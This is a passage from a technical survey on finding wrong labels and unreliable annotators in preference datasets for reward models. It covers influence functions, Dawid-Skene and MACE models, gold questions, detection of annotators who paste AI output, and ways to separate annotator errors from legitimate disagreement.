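A language model can also read the prompt and both responses and choose the better one. Unlike a reward model, it can follow the annotators' guidelines, explain its choice and label the pair a tie. As with single labels, the instructions to the model shouldn't reveal the annotator's choice.

The order of the responses can accidentally affect which labels a language model judge disputes, because these models often favour a response for its position. Suppose a judge picks the first response in 60% of evenly matched pairs. If the chosen response always comes first, the judge will dispute 40% of these labels, and if it always comes second, 60%. Yeh and Li therefore show the responses in random order. This removes the bias on average, but the verdict on a single pair can still depend on the order. Asking the judge twice, once in each order, and counting a changed answer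 as a tie solves this but doubles the number of model calls.

Repeated answers can also show how sure a judge is. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each HH pair four times without regard to the recorded label. They accepted a verdict if at least three answers matched, and called the pair "vague" if the answers split two to two. This rule misses many pairs on which GPT-4 has no preference. If GPT-4 chose at random each time, at least three answers would still match in 62.5% of cases. Requiring all four to match would cut that to 12.5%.

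### Influence functions

Influence functions measure how a training label affects a model's performance on a small set of trusted pairs, also called a validation set. If giving a training pair slightly more weight would make the model worse on the trusted pairs, its label is suspicious. The formula that Min and colleagues use for reward models is

I(d) = −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Here ℓ(d) is the loss on the training pair d, and L(V) is the total loss on the trusted set V. The gradient ∇ lists how fast a loss rises as each model parameter increases. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. A positive result means that giving d more weight in training would raise the loss on the trusted set.

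A small example without H shows why this works for preferences. If the gradient is (2, 1) for the trusted set and (1, 2) for a training pair, the influence is −(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) = −4, so the pair helps. Reversing the pair's label turns its gradient in the opposite direction, for example to (−1, −2), and the influence becomes +4. (The gradient's length usually changes as well, because a surprising label pushes harder on the model.)

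In practice, H can't be left out. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) used both versions to remove harmful pairs from about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Without H, the method did about as well as removing pairs at random. With H, removing 10% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The test was hard because the original posts were left out to save computation, so the reward model couldn't score summaries for accuracy.

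The full matrix H is too large to calculate for a language model. Min and colleagues trained 42 million parameters, so H would have nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an approximation called DataInf, which replaces the inverse with products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and calculating the influence scores took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and was about as accurate.

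Auditors usually measure the loss on the trusted set, but this may not be the best choice. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that using this loss often found fewer wrong labels than using other measures of the model's behaviour. An auditor without trusted pairs can use self-influence, which is the effect of a training example on its own loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports that mislabelled examples often have high self-influence because the rest of the data doesn't support them. Rare but correct examples often have high self-influence too, so this method will also flag some of them.

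### Tests with planted errors

Min and colleagues planted two kinds of error in samples of 15,000 HH pairs. For the first, they marked the longer response as chosen in 20% of the pairs, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For the second, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated how much each response flattered or agreed with the user. The researchers reversed 4.17% of the labels in favour of the more flattering response, using only pairs whose ratings were less than 1.5 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5.

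The trusted sets targeted these errors. One had 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response was chosen, and the other had 171 pairs in which the less flattering response was chosen. The table shows how well each method ranked the reversed labels.

| Method | AUC, length | AUC, flattery | AP, length | AP, flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.237 | 0.121 |
| Low probability of the label | 0.616 | 0.585 | 0.094 | 0.064 |
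| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 | 0.079 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| Random ranking | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.042 |

The last two methods before the random ranking use embeddings. Both join the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, and measure how far each training pair is from the trusted pairs. One uses Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the trusted pairs' average, adjusted for how much they vary in each direction. The other uses the distance to the fifth- or tenth-nearest trusted pair. Min and colleagues chose the model layer and number of neighbours that gave the best AUC on the planted errors. Even with this advantage, the embedding methods were barely better than guessing, as expected, because reversing a label hardly changes the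 distances they measure.

The label's probability ranks pairs in the same order as the reward gap, so its poor result in the table applies to reward gaps too. However, Min and colleagues took the gaps from a single model that had trained on the reversed labels for four epochs. Gaps from several models, each scoring pairs it had not trained on, would probably do better.

Length alone also explains part of the result. In every planted length error, the longer response is marked as chosen, so a rule that flags every pair with a longer chosen response would catch them all. Based on the published counts, it would correctly leave between 28% and 39% of the other pairs unflagged, giving an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70. This rule requires no model, and its AUC is higher than that of every method in the table except influence functions.

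Influence functions also beat the language-model judges. At the same false-alarm rate, their recall was 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's for length and 14.8% higher for flattery. The comparison is not quite even, because the trusted sets targeted the planted errors, while each judge was given only three examples and the published prompt puts the chosen response first. Giving Gemini-1.5-Pro up to 50 examples didn't help. Both judges are old, and current models would probably do better.

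The trusted set can be small, since performance levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for flattery. But the pairs have to resemble the training data. The 145 HelpSteer2 pairs that cut the AUC for length to 0.62 had more varied prompts and responses from a newer model.

### Tests on the original labels

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so Min and colleagues also ranked the original HH labels. The four readers who judged the random HH pairs also judged the 100 most suspicious pairs for each kind of error, again without seeing the labels.

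| Sample | Label reversed | Label confirmed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flattery, most suspicious | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Flattery, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the best evidence that a detector can find real errors in preference pairs. However, the readers agreed with more than a third of the suspicious labels, which is a reason not to correct labels automatically.

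The influence scores probably reflect more than length. The random sample doesn't show how much the method adds to a simple length check, because it includes pairs in which the shorter response won. But the longer response won in 57% of pairs in the HH validation set. If all 13 errors in the random sample were among such pairs, their error rate would be about 23%, roughly half the 47% among the suspicious pairs.

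Min and colleagues also used influence scores to bring a simulated annotator's judgments closer to those of a simulated expert. Both were formulas that added up HelpSteer2 ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but with different weights. At first they agreed on about 73% of 8,218 pairs. With 432 expert-labelled pairs as the trusted set, the researchers used influence scores to split the annotator's labels into a more harmful and a less harmful half, then fitted new weights that best separated the two. Agreement rose by 15.8%, whereas using Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours instead lowered it. A real annotator might also rate correctness differently from the expert, but in the simulation both used the same ratings.

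### Biased models and biased trusted sets

Training a reward model on biased labels can make the unbiased ones look like errors. Suppose the shorter response is better in half of all pairs. Careless annotators supply 60% of the labels and always choose the longer response, while careful annotators supply the rest and are always right. In pairs where the shorter response is better, 60% of the labels are therefore wrong. A reward model that fits these labels gives the shorter response a 40% chance of winning in those pairs, so every correct label has a gap of −0.41 and every wrong one has a gap of +0.41. Flagging negative gaps would flag only correct labels from the careful annotators and miss all the errors.

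Averaging ten such models doesn't help, because they all learn the same bias. Cao and colleagues' method can even make the bias worse, because it estimates an annotator's reliability from how likely their labels are under the model. The careful annotators could end up with the lower reliability estimates and less weight in the next round of training.

Models trained on other data avoid this loop only if they don't share the bias. A preference for long or agreeable answers is common enough that a committee or a judge may well have it too.

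With influence functions, the bias can come from the trusted set. When Min and colleagues replaced their trusted pairs with ones in which the longer response had won, the AUC for planted length errors fell from 0.800 to 0.202. Reversing the new ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, almost the same as the original, so the two sets made the detector flag opposite length preferences as errors. The choice of trusted pairs also affects the model retrained on corrected labels. When the researchers reversed the labels ranked most harmful using the original set, the retrained model got better at pairs with a shorter chosen response and worse at the others.

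A trusted set should therefore include both pairs in which the longer response is better and pairs in which the shorter one is. Min and colleagues could still detect the planted errors with a mixed set, though less well than with the targeted one. An auditor should also compare the flagged pairs with the whole dataset. If the shorter response won in 43% of all pairs but in 90% of the flagged ones, the detector has probably learned the annotators' preference for longer responses. In that case, people should judge a sample of the flagged pairs without seeing the labels before anyone changes those labels.

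## Finding annotators whose work stands out

One wrong label is weak evidence of carelessness, but when an annotator has labelled hundreds of items, an auditor can look for a pattern. A single careless person can also account for many of a dataset's errors. Auditors can only check individual annotators if the dataset records who gave each label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that 115 people labelled HH, but the published data don't link them to their labels.

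### Simple measures for each annotator

The most direct measure is how often an annotator agrees with others on shared items. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, calculate the share of an annotator's labels that match those of each other annotator, then average these shares.

When an annotator is compared with the majority label, the majority has to exclude that annotator's own vote. Suppose three people label each pair. Two of them are right 80% of the time and the third flips a coin. The third matches each colleague only half the time, but matches the majority of all three 66% of the time, because the third person's vote decides the majority whenever the other two split. Agreement rates are also imprecise when annotators share few items. With 30 shared items, an agreement rate of 60% has a 95% interval from 42% to 75%.

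For comments, the auditor can average the embedding similarity between an annotator's comments and those of others on the same items. *Finding Common Ground* (Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues, 2023) had four people write down the events mentioned in conversations between friends or relatives. It paired the written events one to one and gave unmatched ones a score of zero. The same people also labelled what the speakers believed, which gives a kappa for each pair of annotators.

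| Annotators | Similarity of written events | Kappa for labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

On both tasks, the three pairs with the lowest similarity all include annotator 2. Markowska and colleagues used these scores to decide which annotators to keep. Averages would have shown a smaller gap (0.59 for annotator 2 and 0.69 to 0.75 for the others), because annotator 2 also lowers everyone else's average. With only a few annotators, it is better to look at the pairs. Low similarity can also come from short comments or an unusual style, so someone should read a sample before drawing conclusions.

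Some checks don't require shared items. Two 300-word responses take most people over two minutes to read, so an annotator who usually chooses after ten seconds isn't reading them. If the order of responses is random, a careful annotator picks the first one about half the time. Over 100 pairs the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so picking the first response 70 times is very unlikely to be chance. But in a pool of 3,600 careful annotators, about ten will still be more than three standard deviations from half. Long comments repeated word for word across items or accounts are also suspicious, though short ones such as "good answer" are not.

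### The Dawid-Skene model

An annotator's average agreement with colleagues gives every colleague equal weight, so a careful annotator among careless ones looks careless too. A model published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979 solves this by estimating the true labels and the annotators' accuracy together.

Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and that A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. The first annotator votes A and the other two vote B. If A is right, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 for A, even though the majority voted for B. Six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 would have to vote B to outvote the first one.

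In practice nobody knows the accuracies, so the method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority votes, and alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current accuracies to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item, as in the example.
2. Use these probabilities to recalculate each annotator's accuracy. In the example A has a probability of 0.8, so the first annotator gets credit for 0.8 of a correct label and the other two for 0.2 each.

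The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the result may be only a local optimum, so different starting values can lead to different estimates.

The full model replaces the single accuracy with a confusion matrix. Its entry C(t, k) is the probability that the annotator gives label k when the true label is t. If γ_i(t) is the current probability that t is the true label of item i, and π(t) is the overall share of items with true label t, the two steps are

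γ_i(t) ∝ π(t) × the product of C_j(t, y_ij) over the item's annotators j

C_j(t, k) = (sum of γ_i(t) over the items that j labelled k) / (sum of γ_i(t) over all items that j labelled)

where y_ij is annotator j's label for item i. The second step also updates π(t) to the average of γ_i(t).

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this to preference pairs with three labels, one for each response and one for a tie. An annotator who avoids committing has high values in the "tie" column. The average of the diagonal serves as a reliability score. When the responses appear in random order, a matrix for "first" and "second" can reveal only whether an annotator tends to favor one position. If the auditor renames the options "longer" and "shorter", the matrix can also show whether the annotator picks the longer response when the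 shorter one is better.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid-Skene on simulated annotators, with three, five or seven votes per item. The method beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points. The gain was 3.0–3.5 points without hostile annotators, and 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. A simpler scheme, which raised an annotator's weight, up to a cap, each time they agreed with the consensus, barely beat majority voting because both experts and mediocre annotators typically reached the cap. The simulation probably favours Dawid-Skene, since its annotators made mistakes independently, as the model assumes.

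Few projects use probabilistic models to combine labels. Klie and colleagues surveyed papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation, and found only three datasets whose labels were combined this way.

### MACE

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a simpler relative of Dawid-Skene. It assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or guesses according to a personal habit, such as always answering "no". An annotator's competence is the probability that they give the true label without guessing. Someone who knows the answer half the time and flips a coin otherwise has a competence of 0.5 but an accuracy of 75%. For a scale with five ratings, MACE estimates five numbers per annotator and Dawid-Skene estimates 20, so MACE needs less data.

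USC/ISI's web page for its MACE software, *Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation*, describes ten annotators who split five to five between "yes" and "no". If one of the "yes" voters is an expert and one of the "no" voters always says "no", the answer is probably "yes". *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* reports that the model became more accurate when the data included control items with known answers. Keeping only the items the model was most confident about also raised accuracy, but left some items without a label.

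### Few shared items and shared mistakes

These models can work without gold labels because agreement rates depend on accuracy. With two equally likely options and independent mistakes, the agreement rate a between two annotators with accuracies p₁ and p₂ satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With two annotators, the agreement rate gives only one equation for two unknown accuracies. An agreement rate of 70% fits two people who are each right 82% of the time, but also one who is always right and one who is right 70% of the time. Adding a third annotator gives three agreement rates for three unknowns, which makes the equations solvable. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the agreement rates are 58%, 58% and 52%, and solving the equations recovers the three accuracies.

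The estimates are unreliable when annotators share few items, because small changes in agreement can shift them a lot. If the two weaker annotators happened to agree 54% of the time instead of 52%, the best annotator's estimated accuracy would fall from 90% to 78%. With 100 shared items, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 5 percentage points.

In some datasets, each item has only one annotator. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with one such case, in which chatbot users compare two answers to their own prompts and the platform can't arrange for other people to judge the same item. It cites earlier work that estimates annotators' quality together with a model that predicts the labels, so that annotators can be compared with the model's predictions instead of with each other. But like RE-PO, this approach can rate biased annotators as the most reliable.

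Dawid-Skene has the same weakness when most annotators share a bias. If two out of three annotators always choose the longer response, the majority votes that the method starts from will always be for that response, and it will rate those two annotators as perfectly accurate. If the longer response is better in only half of the pairs, a third annotator who is always right will appear to be guessing at random.

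Gold labels help against both problems. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, researchers held the true labels of a trusted subset fixed and initialised each annotator's confusion matrix from their errors on that subset. In-house experts, who had no such record, started with 50 imaginary correct labels. This strong assumption could hide an expert's poor work.

### Gold questions and attention checks

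A gold question is an item with a gold label that the auditor mixes in with ordinary items. The number of gold questions needed depends on the gap in accuracy between good and poor annotators. The table shows how well a test made of these questions separates annotators who are right 90% of the time from those who are right 70% of the time.

| Gold questions | Correct answers needed to pass | 90% annotators who fail | 70% annotators who pass |
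|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 19% | 49% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 41 | 34 | 5% | 5% |

Forty-one is the smallest number that keeps both error rates below 5%. Even then, if only one annotator in ten is poor, about three in ten of those who fail will be good annotators who were unlucky.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modelled how annotators adjust their effort when a company can't observe it directly and pays a bonus to those who pass a test of gold questions. Extra questions would quickly remove the role of luck if effort were fixed, but a careful annotator who is almost certain to pass can relax a little and still get the bonus. Annotators therefore drift towards the pass mark, where luck matters most. As a result, the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n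 is the number of gold questions. At that rate, cutting the variance to a tenth of its value at 50 questions would take about 2,500 questions. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred.

Liu and colleagues also argue that gold questions need a clear answer and should look like ordinary items. They take candidates from the pairs where a reward model predicts the winner with the most confidence, and suggest that experts screen them. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded choice for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. These pairs are easy, so they test attention more than judgement on close calls. If the reward model is biased towards long answers, annotators with the same bias may also do better on the gold questions.

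Annotators can easily spot a check that contains an instruction, such as "please select Response 2". If the set of gold questions is small, they can also recognise repeated questions and share the answers. Liu and colleagues compared instructed checks with hidden gold questions on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Ninety people judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were checks.

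| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy, missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden questions separated the groups better, by 11 points compared with 7. With 45 people in each condition and seven pairs per person, the 4-point difference could easily be chance. The instructed checks were also flawed because Liu and colleagues assigned the "correct" response at random. In one published example it was the harmful one, so an annotator who carefully picked the safer response would have failed.

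### Quality checks in Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. The instructions asked annotators to follow their own taste, so disagreement with others couldn't be treated as an error. The median annotator made only 67 comparisons, so adding 41 gold questions per annotator would also be too expensive.

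The researchers checked annotators' attention and written reasons instead. Each annotator first completed ten training tasks. Of these tasks, 9.4% were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant. In one test, for example, one response was the essay the prompt requested, and the others were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Annotators who failed two tests were removed. They averaged about one test each, so few could have failed two unless the tests were unevenly distributed. The checks on whole groups were probably more important. A group of 500 annotators could start the main work only after it had passed 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of its written reasons as medium or high quality. The auditors reviewed a random sample of over 1,000 conversations.

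In the main phase, annotators had to give written reasons for 28% of their choices, and auditors reviewed these in a similar way. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, copied and pasted text, or seemed to be using AI to write. They removed more than 350 annotators in total, equal to almost a tenth of the 3,603 in the dataset. They don't report how many people they removed under each rule or how many removals were mistaken.

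Annotators had to write all their reasons in English, even for conversations in Hindi, Italian, French or Portuguese. Annotators with weaker English were probably more likely to write reasons that auditors rated as poor, or to use AI for help with the language.

### Annotators who use language models

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 people in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged participants who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted text as often as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. With the same five-minute survey, this flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. (The 8% is four people out of 50, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 19%.)

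Some traditional checks failed on these participants. Looking only for fast workers would miss many of them, since the flagged participants took a median of 607 seconds against 372 for the others, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 67% of them correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, although current models answer it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the open questions and clicked through the rest.

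The flagged answers were also unusually alike. On one open question, their average cosine similarity to each other was 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the other answers. An auditor who looks only for comments far from everyone else's will miss this similarity, and people who paste from the same model may even look like the most typical annotators.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but didn't produce good data. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave unrelated or one-word answers. None of these figures are based on confirmed cases, since Xu and Malkin had no way to know who had used AI.

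Researchers who collect free text have the same difficulty. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. The most common signs, each mentioned by 64% of the 44, were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Only five researchers had used automatic detectors. More than a third rejected the submissions they suspected, although Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection isn't yet possible for this kind of text.

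Choices and ratings without comments have no style to examine. For these, Zhang and colleagues have a language model label the same items, then look for agreement between annotators that the model's labels can't explain. For example, among pairs where the model prefers A, people might choose A 70% of the time. Two careful annotators might match on 75% of the pairs they share, while their choices on different pairs would match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The difference, 0.17, shows that they respond to something in the pair itself. Someone who copies the model always chooses A here, so they match a careful annotator 70% of the time whether or not the pairs are the same, and the difference is 0.

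They tested this on a dataset of 10,461 preference pairs with four annotators each. They replaced random shares of the annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, chose at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how well each method told the cheats from the original annotators.

| Method | Average AUC | AUC in the worst tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with others | 0.65 | 0.40 or lower |
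| Dawid-Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 or lower |
| Agreement beyond the model's labels | 0.85 | 0.77 or lower |

An AUC below 0.5 means the cheats tended to score better than the real annotators. Cheats who all copy GPT-4 agree with each other, which raises their scores under the first two methods. The third method had an advantage because its comparison labels also came from GPT-4. When the auditor and the cheats use different models, the auditor's labels often explain less of the cheats' agreement. Some of the original annotators also scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had harder items or were also cheating. An honest annotator whose taste matches the model's would score low too.

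### Harder items and minority views

An annotator can stand out because of the items they received. Suppose colleagues agree with each other on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. An annotator who gets equal numbers of each should agree with them about 75% of the time, while one who gets only easy pairs should reach 90%. A rate of 74% is therefore normal for the first annotator, while 80% is suspicious for the second. Assigning items at random keeps these differences in difficulty small.

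Huang and colleagues state that Dawid-Skene accounts for difficulty, so annotators with many ambiguous items aren't scored lower. This is doubtful, because the model uses the same confusion matrix for easy and hard items. If the model gives A and B equal probability on an item, either answer earns half credit. An annotator who scores 90% on clear items therefore scores 70% overall if half of their items are evenly split like this.

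*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the GLAD model, which accounts for item difficulty. An annotator with ability α labels an item correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where a higher β means an easier item. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2 and 73% of the time when β is 0.5. For an annotator with an ability of 1, the figures are 88% and 62%. Fitting the model can distinguish these two annotators even if the better one mostly gets hard items, provided that enough items have several labels.

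Minority views are harder to recognise. A careless annotator disagrees with everyone, while someone with a minority view usually agrees with some colleagues, so an auditor can look for groups of annotators who agree with each other. In *Finding Common Ground*, annotator 2 had similarly low agreement scores with all three others. That pattern fits carelessness, but among only four annotators a minority could easily be one person. Annotators who copy from the same model also agree with each other, so someone still has to read their comments.

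Differences between annotators are often systematic. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, trained models to predict each person's labels and gave the models a learned representation of each annotator. Performance rose by 4–17% on four datasets with more than 50 annotators. Consistent habits aren't necessarily opinions, though, since someone who always picks the first response is easy to predict too. (Annotators who contradict themselves are a separate problem.)

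It also helps to check which topics the disagreements are about. Differences of opinion tend to cluster in topics such as religion or politics, while a careless annotator will also get simple factual questions wrong. Gold questions should therefore have answers that people with different values would accept. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that checking annotators against the designers' own labels treats them as stand-ins for the designers. If those labels cover contested questions, annotators with minority views will fail however carefully they work.

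## Telling mistakes from legitimate disagreement

An auditor can't tell from error scores and agreement rates whether an unusual label comes from carelessness or a minority view. To find out, the auditor can ask annotators for their reasons, look at what they disagree about, or repeat the question.

### Reasons and second thoughts

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used annotators' reasons for their labels to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 items by whether a statement follows from a text ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They sometimes gave an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each annotator read all the reasons with names removed and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone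 who chose it rejects their own reason.

One text says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the text gives no maximum, and both stood by this. Another chose "entailment", which was clearly a mistake, since all four annotators later rejected the reason for it, including the one who gave it. The remaining label, "contradiction", is harder to classify. The annotator who chose it withdrew the reason, so it counts as an error, but two of the others found the reason sound.

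| Labels kept | Different labels, all items | Labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those an author still supports | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those most other annotators support | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. Since 129 wrong labels can't be spread over 188 items, 188 is probably the number of items with at least one withdrawn reason.) Much of the disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per item still defended by at least one annotator.

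The rise in alpha to 0.69 is partly automatic, because deleting labels that colleagues reject is bound to increase agreement. The deletions also removed at least 107 labels that an annotator had chosen and still supported. An auditor who wants to keep minority views should therefore not delete labels on the basis of a vote among colleagues alone.

Authors' second thoughts aren't fully reliable either. Someone may withdraw a good reason after reading three colleagues who disagree, or defend a bad one, as Wu's participants defended choices they had never made. It is safer to combine both kinds of evidence:

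| Author, on a second look | Other careful readers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the label | Reject it | Mistake |
| Withdraws the label | Accept it | Ambiguous item, or an author who gave in |
| Keeps the label | Accept it | Legitimate disagreement |
| Keeps the label | Reject it | Minority view, or misread guidelines |

In the last case, someone has to check the label against the guidelines. A label that violates them is an error, even if the annotator firmly believes it is correct.

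The method is labor-intensive. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes per item for all four combined. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested it only on this one task, but it could also be used on preference pairs. In a large dataset, it is realistic only for a sample or for items that a detector has already flagged.

### Language models as judges of reasons

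Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious by several methods and compared the rankings with the 129 errors. GPT-4 scored the annotators' reasons, while data maps used only the labels. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) did the same without human-written reasons. Four open models wrote reasons for each possible label, then scored how well each reason supported the label.

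| Ranking method | AP | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.147 | 15 |
| Data maps | 0.228 | 24 |
| Best EVADE set-up (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.268 | 31 |
| GPT-4, reading the human reasons | 0.313 | 46 |
| Votes from 100 crowdworkers | 0.325 | 35 |
| Votes from the four annotators | 0.408 | 42 |
| Colleagues' support for the reasons | 0.465 | 47 |
| The four annotators' votes, ties broken by data maps | 0.504 | not given |

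A label counts as an error only if every annotator who chose it withdraws it, which gives an advantage to methods based on the four annotators' votes. If each annotator had the same 11% chance of withdrawing a label, independently of the others, a label chosen by one annotator would count as an error 11% of the time, and a label chosen by two only about 1% of the time. Labels that only one person chose are therefore more likely to count as errors, whether or not they are worse.

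GPT-4's false alarms are more worrying for an auditor. Of the 100 labels it rated most suspicious, 46 were errors. Of the other 54, at least 43 were valid labels on items with several valid labels, and at most 11 were the only valid label for their item. Most of the false alarms were therefore legitimate disagreement flagged as error. An auditor should check for this kind of false alarm in any model, including newer ones.

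In EVADE, annotators gave an average of 1.76 labels per item, but the models wrote reasons for 2.87 to 3 of the three possible labels. A model's ability to defend a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is defensible. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, was about as good as random ranking at finding the errors.

Zuo and colleagues then removed suspected errors and trained two small models to predict how 100 crowdworkers had split their votes on other items. Removing the errors the annotators had identified made predictions worse. The distance between the predicted and actual votes, measured by KL divergence (0 means identical), rose from 0.170 to 0.251 for one model. Removing the errors language models had identified improved F1 in all 24 runs but increased the distance in 23 of them.

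The test can't show which of the labels the annotators withdrew were mistakes and which were good, because KL divergence favours training data with many labels per item. It heavily penalises a prediction that gives almost no probability to a label some people chose. Training with all three labels equally likely for every item gave a distance of 0.118, better than any set of human labels, even though those uniform labels carry no information about the items.

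### Causes of split preferences

When annotators' reasons aren't available, an auditor can read the items they disagreed about and look for a cause. *Diverging Preferences* does this for pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 where annotators chose opposite responses, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The pairs it covers make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 of these pairs per dataset, and three of them tested it on another 50 from each, agreeing with a kappa of just under 0.6.

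| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, so it's easy to see why people would differ. In a fifth of the MultiPref cases, both responses were refusals, and annotators disagreed about which refusal was better.

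The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste, not annotator error. The shares make this plausible but don't prove it, because the list of causes has no entry for a misclick or a careless reading. "Errors" refers to mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed and others may have considered minor. Any two responses also differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a reasonable cause will nearly always find one. An auditor could test for this by secretly reversing one label in some unanimous pairs and mixing them in with the real disagreements. If readers attribute most of those splits to taste too, the shares are weak evidence of how often annotators err.

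### Items, annotators and task format

Some disagreement may come from how the question is asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 HH pairs. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, compared the two responses and said how much better one was. Two students judged each pair, and the same two did so in both formats.

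Agreement was about equally high for ratings (weighted kappa 0.48) and comparisons (0.43), which doesn't support the common belief that comparisons produce better data. But the students disagreed about different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two scores were at least three points apart, which applied to 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 means the sets are identical. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item.

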